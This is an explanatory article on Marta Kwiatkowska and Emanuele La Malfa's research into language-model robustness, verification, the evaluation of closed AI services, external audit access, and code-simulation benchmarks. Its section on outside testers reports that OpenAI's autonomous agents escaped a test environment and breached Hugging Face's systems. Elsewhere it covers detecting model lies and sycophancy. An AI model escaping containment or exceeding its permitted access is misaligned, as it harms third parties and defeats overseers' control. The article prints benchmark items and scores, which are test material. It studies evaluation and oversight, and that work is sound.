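# Marta Kwiatkowska, Emanuele La Malfa and the evaluation of large language models

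## Who wrote which papers, and how they define robustness

Marta Kwiatkowska is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a computing system behaves as its designers intended. Emanuele La Malfa, a computer scientist who did his doctorate under her supervision, studies the reliability of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their joint papers concern robustness. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

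Kwiatkowska came to this subject from probabilistic model checking. A model checker takes a description of a system as a set of states and the moves between them, then explores every possible execution. Its result therefore amounts to a proof, whereas testing covers only a sample. In her research overview, *Marta Kwiatkowska*, she describes leading the development of PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. PRISM can calculate, for example, the expected power use of a body-sensor network in its first hour. In 2017 she gave a conference keynote on safety verification for neural networks. The University of Oxford's page *Marta Kwiatkowska* lists La Malfa as her doctoral student from 2019 to 2023, with the thesis title *On Robustness for Natural Language Processing*.

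### The papers and their authors

Kwiatkowska and La Malfa co-wrote four of the papers discussed here. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measures how much a text can change before a network classifies it differently. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest set of words that is enough to determine a prediction. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, criticises the definition of robustness behind this kind of work. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023), a revision of a 2022 paper, examines what language models encode about grammar.

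Kwiatkowska is not an author of La Malfa's three later papers. La Malfa, Petrov, Frieder, Weinhuber, Burnell, Nazar, Cohn, Shadbolt and Wooldridge wrote *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in 2024. It discusses models that users can reach only through a provider's web page or programming interface. It cites *The King is Naked* (2022), which Kwiatkowska co-wrote, for the point that language models still fail on the hardest cases of simple tasks.

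Kwiatkowska also did not co-write the two papers on code simulation, which is working out what a program returns by following its instructions without running it. La Malfa wrote *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024) with Weinhuber, Torre, Lin, Cohn, Shadbolt and Wooldridge, and co-wrote the follow-up, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025).

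Kwiatkowska's own work on code is with Pedro Orvalho. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), they rewrote programs without changing what the programs do and checked whether models' answers stayed the same. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026), written with Guillem Alenyà and Felip Manyà, they had models pass optimisation problems to a MaxSAT solver, which looks for a solution that meets every mandatory logical condition and minimises the total weight of the optional conditions it violates.

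| Year | Authors | Kwiatkowska an author? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | La Malfa and colleagues | Yes | How far can a text move before its classification changes? |
| 2021 | La Malfa and colleagues | Yes | Which words suffice to guarantee a prediction? |
| 2021 | La Malfa and Kwiatkowska | Yes | Is distance between word vectors the right measure for language? |
| 2022, revised 2023 | La Malfa and colleagues | Yes | Does a model's encoding of syntax survive word swaps? |
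| 2024 | La Malfa and colleagues | No | What does closed access do to evaluation? |
| 2024 | La Malfa and colleagues | No | Can a language model simulate code? |
| 2025 | La Malfa and colleagues | No | Can code simulation stand in for other demanding tasks? |
| 2025 | Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | Yes | Do answers about a program survive a harmless rewriting? |
| 2026 | Orvalho and colleagues | Yes | Does a MaxSAT solver make optimisation answers reliable? |

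### Robustness as distance

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In training, it learns to predict a token from the surrounding or preceding text. To write, a chatbot's model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. La Malfa and colleagues note in the JAIR paper that most models pick tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, rather than always taking the most probable one. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

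The networks in the papers of 2020 and 2021 do something simpler. They are classifiers: a film review goes in, and one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative", comes out. Like language models, they begin by turning each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. If each word becomes *d* numbers, a text of *l* words becomes a single point *x* in a space of *l* × *d* dimensions, and it makes sense to ask how far one text lies from another. The classical definition, which came to language from image recognition, uses that distance. A classifier *f* is robust at *x* up to a distance ε if

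f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance or the largest change in any one coordinate. The definition is local, meaning it applies to one text at a time, so a model can satisfy it for one review and fail it for the next. It requires only that the label stay the same, so a classifier can be robust on a text it labels incorrectly.

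The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which the condition holds, which is the distance from the text to the nearest point where the label changes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard and impractical for networks of realistic size, so La Malfa and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, they used a tree search that tries replacing one or more words with near neighbours of the same grammatical type. One of their classifiers rated the review "this is art paying homage to art" as positive. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the rating to negative, so the safe radius for that review cannot exceed the distance between the original and the altered text.

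To compute the lower bound, the method draws a box around the text's point, encloses each layer's curved response between straight lines, and uses those lines to calculate a range that contains every output the box can produce. If the original label scores highest throughout that range, every point in the box keeps that label. Because the straight lines also enclose values the network can't produce, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true one.

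The two bounds can lie far apart. On short film reviews with 50-number GloVe embeddings, a widely used kind, the average lower bound was 0.007 of the embedding's diameter and the average upper bound was 0.646, about ninety times as much. Part of that gap arises because the authors entered the full diameter as the upper bound wherever the search found no harmful substitute. Still, an auditor with both figures has a proof about a very small region, a list of known failures, and no knowledge of what lies between. The proofs also weakened as embeddings grew. With embeddings trained on the classification task itself, the average lower bound on the same reviews fell from 0.278 at five numbers per word to 0.002 at a hundred.

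The 2021 paper turned the same definition into a method of explanation. An optimal robust explanation is the cheapest set of words (with equal costs, the smallest) such that, if those words stay fixed, no permitted change to the others can alter the label. One algorithm for finding it works by elimination:

1. Propose a set of words to hold fixed.
2. Ask a verification program whether any permitted change to the remaining words alters the label.
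3. If none does, stop: the set is the explanation.
4. If one does, record which words it changed. Any valid explanation must contain at least one of them.
5. Choose the cheapest set that includes a word from every recorded change, and return to step 2.

For the ten-word input "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", with changes of up to 0.05 allowed around each word, La Malfa and colleagues report an explanation that contains every word except "not", "you" and "of". No robust explanation exists without "Derrida", so some such change to that word alone flips the verdict. They count this as bias, because a proper name should not decide whether a review is favourable.

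They also checked Anchors, a popular tool that uses sampling to pick out the words that explain a prediction. On short reviews, its explanations of one family of networks had an average precision of 0.996, meaning that the label almost always stayed the same when the tool varied the other words. Only 12.5 per cent of these explanations passed the verifier. The researchers note that Anchors does not guarantee robustness, but the result shows that an explanation can hold for nearly every sample and still have a counterexample close by. That counterexample may not matter, since the verifier also searches points that correspond to no word.

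### Robustness as meaning

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska start from that difficulty and argue that distance between word vectors is the wrong measure for language. Almost every point in the space around a word is not a word, so a proof can fail because of an input that nobody could type. Restricting the test to real words removes this problem but leaves only word-for-word substitution. A model that passes on "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". Nearby words can also differ in meaning, because many embeddings place words together when they occur in similar contexts, which brings "good" close to "bad". A model that treats those two words alike meets the formal definition of robustness, even though it is useless for judging reviews.

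Their alternative, semantic robustness, replaces the ball of radius ε with a linguistic rule, such as "negate the sentence". Let *p* be the model's performance on the ordinary task and *p′* its performance on the texts that the rule produces. The model is semantically robust to the rule if the average of *p′* is at least *p* − τ, where τ is a small tolerance. The requirement also differs, because the rule can change the correct label. When "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good", the label should change, and the model has to get the new one right. Someone must therefore supply the correct labels. The formal definition assumes an infallible oracle for this, and in practice the authors wrote sentence templates whose labels they knew in advance.

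In the main experiment they trained 20 small networks of each of four designs on film reviews. Average accuracy on the ordinary test set was about 0.90 for every design. On negated sentences built from the templates it was between 0.40 and 0.48, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Networks trained to be robust in the distance sense did little better. One design stayed at about 0.4, and another rose from 0.38 to 0.50 at best. BERT, a much larger language model pre-trained on general text, only matched the small networks' 0.90 on the ordinary test but reached 0.79 on the negated sentences.

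The size of the failure depends on the sentences tested. The simplest design scored 0.40 on the templates but 0.63 on negated sentences from a collection that Jeremy Barnes and colleagues published in 2019. The experiment is good evidence that a model with a high test score can still fail on negation, but weaker evidence of how often such a model would fail on real reviews.

The two then studied language models' internal vectors with Matthew Wicker, another of Kwiatkowska's former doctoral students. Earlier researchers had found that a probe, a small network trained for the purpose, can recover a sentence's grammatical structure from these vectors. La Malfa and colleagues tested whether this still works when a few words change but the grammar does not. They swapped words for synonyms, used an automatic parser to favour swaps that left the structure intact, and recorded the worst result among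 several attempts for each sentence. One probe had to find the root, the word on which the rest of the sentence depends, usually the main verb. With at most two words changed, its accuracy fell by 0.50 on BERT's last layer and by 0.44 on GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The drops varied so widely across the six collections of text that the difference between BERT and GloVe means little, but BERT's sensitivity to context did not make it visibly more stable.

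These drops need careful interpretation for three reasons. The swaps preserve grammar better than meaning; for example, one changed "close to the Hudson River" to "finis to the Hudson River". Taking the worst of several attempts measures what an adversary could achieve, not the effect of ordinary rewording. The probes were also networks, with around ten million parameters, so some of the fragility may come from the probes rather than from BERT.

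### Why the proofs stop at small, open models

The certificates of 2020 and 2021 covered networks that were tiny even then. The explanation method ran on networks of at most six layers and about 20,000 parameters, with each word represented by five numbers and texts of up to 100 words. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly nine million times as many. Running time was already a problem on these small networks. When La Malfa and colleagues widened the permitted change from 0.01 to 0.1, the average running time of the faster of their two algorithms rose from about 8 seconds to about 2,540, with very wide variation between inputs.

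Lack of access is a separate obstacle that faster computers would not remove. The verifier needs the weights of every layer, the functions that connect them and the embedding in which the box is drawn to carry that box through a network. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, supplies all of this, but a closed service returns only text. The search for harmful substitutions needs much less. It mainly uses the model's predictions on altered inputs, and its confidence helps decide where to look next. An outside auditor of a closed service can therefore still show that a model fails, but cannot use these verification methods to prove that it won't.

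In the 2024 JAIR paper, La Malfa and colleagues cite the 2021 work for the statement that such certificates "do not scale beyond small-scale models", and recommend approximate methods and probabilistic guarantees instead. They also suggest that providers return some internal states and output scores along with the text. Nothing in Kwiatkowska's recent papers suggests that such certificates now scale to the models she tests. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, whose revised study includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, write that reliable reasoning about code needs formal guarantees that current language models cannot provide. In the 2026 MaxSAT paper, a solver outside the network guarantees the best solution to the problem as the language model encoded it, but whether the model encoded the right problem still has to be tested.

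## Testing a language model that can be reached only as a service

Closed access limits other kinds of analysis as well as formal proofs. In the 2024 JAIR paper on Language-Models-as-a-Service (LMaaS), La Malfa and colleagues argue that the most powerful and riskiest models are the hardest to analyse, because users can reach them only through a web page or a programming interface (API). They group the difficulties under accessibility, reproducibility, reliability and trustworthiness, roughly the order in which an evaluator encounters them.

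### Licences and price

An evaluator has to accept the provider's commercial terms before sending any questions. La Malfa and colleagues compared the terms of the main services of 2023 and 2024 and found that every provider disclaimed the accuracy of its model's output. Three services (Jurassic, Inflection's Pi and Microsoft's Copilot in Bing) did not let users keep full access if they refused to have their prompts collected. Pi and Copilot also had no API. Unofficial workarounds exist for some services without one, but they may breach the licence and make the results less dependable.

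Most providers charge by the token or the character, and the software that splits text into tokens produces many more of them for some languages than for others. Some languages cost up to fifteen times as much as English, so a test that costs $200 in English could cost $3,000 in the worst-affected language. Large evaluations are expensive even in English. La Malfa and colleagues estimated that repeating HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, would cost about $18,250 at prices like those of GPT-3.5-turbo, excluding staff and machines. These figures describe the services of that time, so a new multilingual test would need its own token count.

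An outsider can report such costs or use an open-weight model instead. A small one such as LLaMA-7B ran on a single graphics processor with 28 gigabytes of memory. Only the provider can change the licence, the tokenisation or the price. La Malfa and colleagues recommend prices that reflect local economic conditions. They also want providers to give auditors the source code, or at least a very thorough description of the model, with restrictions on sharing it.

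### Models that change and answers that vary

On 11 May 2023 OpenAI removed GPT-3.5-legacy from its list of available models, so nobody can now repeat an experiment that used it. A provider can also replace the model behind a web page without users noticing, and La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that models accessed through APIs have suddenly changed their behaviour too.

One way to check for a silent update is to compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each answer to a fixed set of prompts, then repeat the process later and compare the hashes. This is unreliable because two different models can give the same answer, and one model can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but users reported that answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still varied, and the web versions did not offer the setting.

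Evaluators therefore need to ask the same question several times. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the share of correct answers in *k* independent attempts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). With *p* = 0.7 and ten attempts, that is about 0.14, so a fall from seven correct answers to five is weak evidence that the model has changed. An outsider can run a larger test at regular intervals and look for a shift in the score that is too big to be chance.

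La Malfa and colleagues recommend that providers keep old versions running, announce changes in advance and offer a fully repeatable mode, none of which anyone else can do. They also recommend a hash of the model's parameters and a public log of versions, so that researchers can match each result to the model that produced it. They accept that attackers could go on exploiting weaknesses in old versions that newer versions fix. As an alternative to keeping old versions running, researchers could register tests that the provider reruns at every update.

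Users must still trust a provider that publishes a hash of its model, because without the parameters they cannot check that the hashed model is the one that answered. This remains a problem in 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) states that users cannot verify which model produced a response, and proposes a cryptographic remedy in which the provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model generated each answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. With that overhead, proofs for a sample of an auditor's queries look more realistic than proofs for every response. The proofs would establish which model answered, but the auditor would still have to judge the answers.

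### Contamination and claims of emergent abilities

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, can raise a score through memorization alone. Developers train on enormous amounts of text from the web, and the questions and answers of many standard tests are on public sites such as GitHub. La Malfa and colleagues describe a second route, which they call user contamination. An evaluator sends a new test to a service, and the provider keeps the prompts and trains on them, which spoils the test for later versions of that model.

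They cite a 2023 paper, since withdrawn, which reported that GPT-4 could ace exams at MIT. A re-analysis suggested that contamination, among other faults, may have affected the results. Contamination is difficult to detect. The usual check is to search the training data or the model's output for word sequences from the test, but finding none does not rule out a reworded copy. Keeping test files out of plain text on the web is not enough to prevent contamination, since a model with browsing and code tools can unpack them.

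An outsider can write new questions, use them only once, refuse data collection where the service allows it, and apply statistical methods that estimate whether a model has seen a given text. But good questions take a lot of expert work, and having a model generate them may produce a test that is already easy for it. Only the provider can check the training data directly. La Malfa and colleagues propose a shared registry that would let researchers check whether particular test questions, or near copies, are in a model's training set without seeing the rest of the data. Developers could also use it to keep tests out of future training. Until such tools exist, La Malfa and colleagues would discourage researchers from reporting benchmark results on services that collect prompts.

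The same lack of information affects claims about emergent abilities, which appear as models grow and do not follow directly from their training data. Without that data, an outsider cannot tell whether a task was new to the model. The scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right, and errors in the digits are independent. Raising the accuracy per digit from 0.80 to 0.95 then raises the score from 0.11 to 0.60. An outsider can reveal the gradual improvement by giving partial credit. The objection that a model copied its answer no longer applies when it solves a problem that nobody had solved before, though its training data may still have included related methods.

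### Explanations that are further output

A chatbot that has labelled a film review "positive" will give a reason if asked. La Malfa and colleagues point out that the model generates this reason as it does any other answer, by continuing the conversation, so the reason may not describe what led to the label. They contrast this with a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests. If a tree mislabels a review because it contains the words "really good", anyone can trace the error to the test for those words.

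A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer, has the same weakness. It often improves performance, but the paper cites experiments in which the improvement persisted even when the reasoning in the prompt contained logical errors. An evaluator therefore learns little from a sensible chain of thought about why the model gave its answer.

An outsider can still reword the question slightly and see whether the explanation stays the same, or remove the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. These tests can show that an explanation is false but not that it is true, and better evidence has to come from inside the model. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that providers release surrogate models, in addition to the internal states and output scores mentioned earlier. Surrogate models translate a closed model's internal activity into features that people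 can interpret.

### What to record

An evaluator can leave a record that lets others judge a result even if the provider withdraws the model. For any test through an interface, that record needs at least six items.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, with any version date, and whether access was by web page or API | A product name can cover several models, and the two routes may not serve the same one |
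| Date of every query | It places the result before or after a known update |
| Settings, including temperature, full instructions and data-collection choice | They affect the answers, and whether the questions may enter later training |
| Number of repeats for each question | It separates a change in the model from chance |
| Tools allowed, such as web search or running code | With them, a model may look up or compute an answer that the test expects it to reason out |
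| Full outputs, unedited | Others can score them again after the model has gone |

With this record, an auditor can state what answers a named service gave, on which dates and under what conditions. The auditor would need a new test to make the same claim about the product a year later.

### How much access an audit needs

Providers have two main reasons for not sharing more information, both given in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, since researchers have used them to extract training text and to train imitations of a model.

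Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend query access, often called black-box access, as the necessary minimum. It works on any kind of model, exposes less than stronger access does, and shows how the actual system behaves. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had argued earlier that year that it is not enough, because a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. Queries also don't let an auditor examine a model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault.

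Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Queries can only supply examples of the model doing so or not doing so. If a classifier with access to the model's internal states could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers in this way. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. To limit leaks, they propose interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the parameters, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

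In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found by experiment that the value of deeper access depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. They trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks. Because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, an auditor who can make enough queries needs little else.

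In the second task, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. An auditing network that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The audited models were tiny classifiers with five input values, and the researchers chose the false responses to look plausible, so the result may not carry over to long written answers. Even so, every interface test assumes that the provider passes on the model's real response to the input it was sent.

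For the third task, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies by four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored detectors by the probability of rating a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors given 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. Those with access to one internal layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On kinds of lie absent from their training, however, even detectors with full access averaged only 0.67, so they could not certify that a model is honest in general.

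### Outside testers and the law in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that, at the start of 2026, outside access still depended on the developer's discretion and often meant queries alone. Exceptions included the American and British government testing institutes and two non-governmental groups, METR and Apollo Research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that no external evaluator had yet piloted full internal access to a closed model.

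Pressure grew after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

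Anthropic then gave METR what it calls employee-like access, and in November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms allow less access than an employee has. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that OpenAI's assessors cannot read its internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

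Evaluators may see evidence that the public does not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. For this reason, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes disclosure of the evaluators' access and terms among its conditions.

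Most of these arrangements are voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers to report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", and the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of the leading AI companies. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, so at least one public body can do so without relying on a provider's goodwill.

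## Testing whether a language model can follow a program step by step

An evaluator who needs fresh questions for a closed service can generate small programs and ask the model what they return, a task called output prediction. Running each program in an ordinary interpreter gives the correct answer, new programs are easy to generate, and a randomly generated one is unlikely to be in the training data. La Malfa and colleagues build their tests this way in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024) and its 2025 follow-up, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*. The follow-up gives a further reason to use programs, which is that many planning and reasoning problems have the same form, so a model that simulates every step correctly will solve them.

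Suppose there are *N* programs *P*ᵢ with inputs *x*ᵢ, and *M* is the model. Its accuracy is

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*M*(*P*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) = *P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)].

The bracket counts 1 if the model's answer matches the interpreter's and 0 if it does not.

### Straight-line programs and critical paths

A straight-line program runs each instruction once, from top to bottom. In the example below, "+=" adds the value on the right to the variable on the left, "-=" subtracts it, and "=" copies it.

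| Instruction | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | -1 | 0 | -6 |
| a1 += a2 | -1 | -6 | -6 |
| a0 = a2 | -6 | -6 | -6 |
| a0 -= a0 | 0 | -6 | -6 |
| a1 = a0 | 0 | 0 | -6 |
| a0 -= a2 | 6 | 0 | -6 |

Only the third and fourth instructions determine the final value of a1. The third sets a0 to zero, whatever it held before, and the fourth copies that zero into a1. These two instructions are called the critical path of a1.

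La Malfa and colleagues generated programs of 10 to 50 instructions, in three runs of 30 programs each. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Jurassic-Ultra, LLaMA2-70B and CodeLlama-34b-Instruct, and later added LLaMA3-70B. None of the models could run code. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the first five. All five did worse on longer programs, and Jurassic-Ultra and the two older LLaMA models failed even on short ones. Most errors, including more than 95 per cent of GPT-4's, came in responses that gave only a final result, without the steps.

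The second benchmark used programs of 20 or 30 instructions with critical paths of 5 to 20. Accuracy tended to fall as the critical path grew. An early version of the 2024 paper concluded that the models could not take the shortcut, but the 2025 paper concludes that GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B could. The experiment cannot easily settle this, because a model that worked through every line would also do worse with a longer critical path. That is because only mistakes on the path affect the answer. A clearer test would keep the path fixed and add irrelevant lines.

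In one error, GPT-4 applied a program's instructions in the wrong order. The program doubled a3 from 10 to 20, copied it into a4 and then changed a3 again. GPT-4 found the copy instruction but applied the later changes to a3 first, so it answered 22 instead of 20.

### Loops and compounding errors

In the third benchmark, a model must give the results of several independent loops. If it gets each loop wrong with probability δ, and the errors are independent, it gets all *k* loops right with probability (1 − δ)^*k*. For nine loops and an error rate of 5 per cent, that probability is only 63 per cent.

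La Malfa and colleagues estimated δ from Levenshtein similarity, a lenient measure based on how few characters must change to turn one answer into another. In one example with five loops, a model answered [-1024, 1024, -1, 21, -20]. The third number should have been 1, so the answer was wrong by only one character. GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B showed no fall in similarity with up to nine loops, but similarity would also stay level if the error rate per loop were constant, even though the share of fully correct answers would fall as loops were added.

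The paper contrasts that failure with a "correct" simulation in which the model explains each loop. In that simulation, the model describes multiplying 1 by -2 ten times and reports -1,024, but the result is 1,024. Evaluators should therefore also check printed examples against an interpreter.

The fourth benchmark tests whether a model is more accurate when it can check its work against equivalent programs. The prompt contains several programs and states that they all return the same result, so the model has a chance to notice a mistake. Reliability is then the probability of making no error plus the probability of making one and recovering. For example, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and recovers from half its errors would reach 90 per cent. With the extra programs, GPT-4 was no more accurate and GPT-3.5-Turbo was much less accurate.

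The fifth benchmark uses nested loops. Two nested loops of ten iterations each run the innermost instruction 100 times, and a third such loop raises this to 1,000 while adding little to the program's text. In general, *k* nested loops of *n* iterations have complexity O(*n*^*k*). The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 fell most sharply beyond *k* = 2 (quadratic complexity). Jurassic and the older LLaMA models were already unreliable beyond a single loop.

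GPT-4 beat LLaMA3-70B on deeply nested loops while writing fewer tokens. Judging from the logs, LLaMA3-70B seemed to try to carry out each instruction, whereas GPT-4 often seemed to guess the result from the pattern. Such shortcuts can be legitimate, since nobody needs to list the steps to see that a loop that starts at -2 and adds 2 ten times must end at 18. But when a shortcut is available, a correct answer does not show that the model simulated the program.

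Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula for compounding error, in which a model with constant accuracy *p* per step and no self-correction completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. Its chance of success drops to one half after about 69 steps if *p* is 0.99, and after about 693 if *p* is 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks.

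They then tested the assumption that accuracy stays constant by giving models a list of words with numbers attached and asking for a running total. Accuracy per step fell over the conversation, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the model's earlier answers. The planted errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. In a single response, models without written reasoning could not reliably add more than about six numbers, whereas GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would mean about one error per 10,000 steps. However, the steps of a sum are easier to reorganise than those of a program, because numbers can be added in any order.

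### Sorting, memorisation and Chain of Simulation

For the sixth benchmark, La Malfa and colleagues gave models eight sorting algorithms, with the names removed, and lists of 10 to 40 numbers. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best on well-known algorithms such as Insertion Sort and Quicksort. Its accuracy had little to do with the algorithm's complexity, and it did well on the longest lists while writing far less than for shorter ones. The researchers call this lazy execution because GPT-3.5-Turbo, unlike GPT-4, outputs a sorted list without simulating the algorithm.

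A sorting test therefore cannot separate simulating the program from recognising that the task is to sort. The paper's appendix also prints identical code for the recursive versions of Insertion Sort and Selection Sort. If the experiment used that code, any difference between those two scores is noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo also made an error with repeated numbers, ordering one list correctly but writing 58 three times instead of four.

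To study memorisation more directly, the researchers paired five familiar programs with slight variations. One pair was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and the Padovan sequence, in which each is the sum of the numbers two and three places before it. These variations change the correct answer, unlike the rewritings that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use. In 50 simulations of each program, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 were accurate on the familiar programs but much less accurate on the variations.

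Chain of Simulation is a prompt meant to prevent this. It tells the model to simulate the program instruction by instruction and report the variables after each iteration before giving the output. A standard chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to think step by step without specifying the steps. Chain of Simulation improved accuracy on the variations, though the 2025 paper calls the gain marginal. The 2024 paper contradicts itself on nested loops. According to the caption for those results, the prompt made GPT-4 worse and LLaMA3-70B better, which would make sense if GPT-4 had been relying on a shortcut.

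With the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 scored zero on one version of Bubble Sort, which the paper describes as a more convoluted way of sorting in descending order. As printed, the code doesn't sort, because it overwrites the smaller of two numbers before saving it, turning [1, 2] into [2, 2]. Any model that answered as if the program sorted its input would score zero.

### From simulation to reasoning

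*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) matches programs with problems in plain language. Straight-line code becomes a story about people exchanging goods, sorting becomes ranking objects, and nested loops become repeated operations. The paper concludes that the code version is a good proxy for the plain-language one in many cases. Models also made similar errors in both, subtracting goods from one person without adding them to another in the stories and reusing outdated values of variables in the code.

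Tracking objects was an exception. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did very well on both versions, but Llama-3.1-405B did much better on the code than on the plain-language questions. Those questions came from an older public dataset, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct could complete some of them almost word for word, so memorisation may have raised the GPT models' scores on them.

Even a close match between the two scores would be limited evidence that they measure the same ability, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests. The samples are also small: for a true accuracy of 0.7, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 90 programs and about 13 with 50. The drops in accuracy for long programs are bigger than that, but small gaps between neighbouring lengths or similar models may be due to chance.

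Sinha and colleagues argue against treating failures on long tasks as failures of reasoning. They gave their models the plan and the necessary facts, so the failures were in execution. Someone can understand long division and still get the fortieth digit wrong. On this view, a low simulation score is weak evidence about whether a model could devise the right method.

In at least one model, training that made it much better at simulating programs did not make it better at repairing software. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, cite results for Meta's Code World Model, which learned from records of running programs. In a version with 8 billion parameters, training on these records raised output prediction on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. The score on SWE-bench Verified,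 a test of fixing real software, went from 18.6 to 18.4.

### Results from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested newer models, without access to tools, on 400 cases from 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. This partly addresses the objection that randomly generated instructions don't resemble code people write. Each case has one input that produces a short run and another that produces a longer run. In one program, the main loop runs 5 times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. For the longer run, the researchers also asked for the values of certain variables at a point inside a loop and just after it.

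| Model and reasoning setting | Short run: output (%) | Long run: output (%) | Values inside loop (%) | Values after loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM 5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

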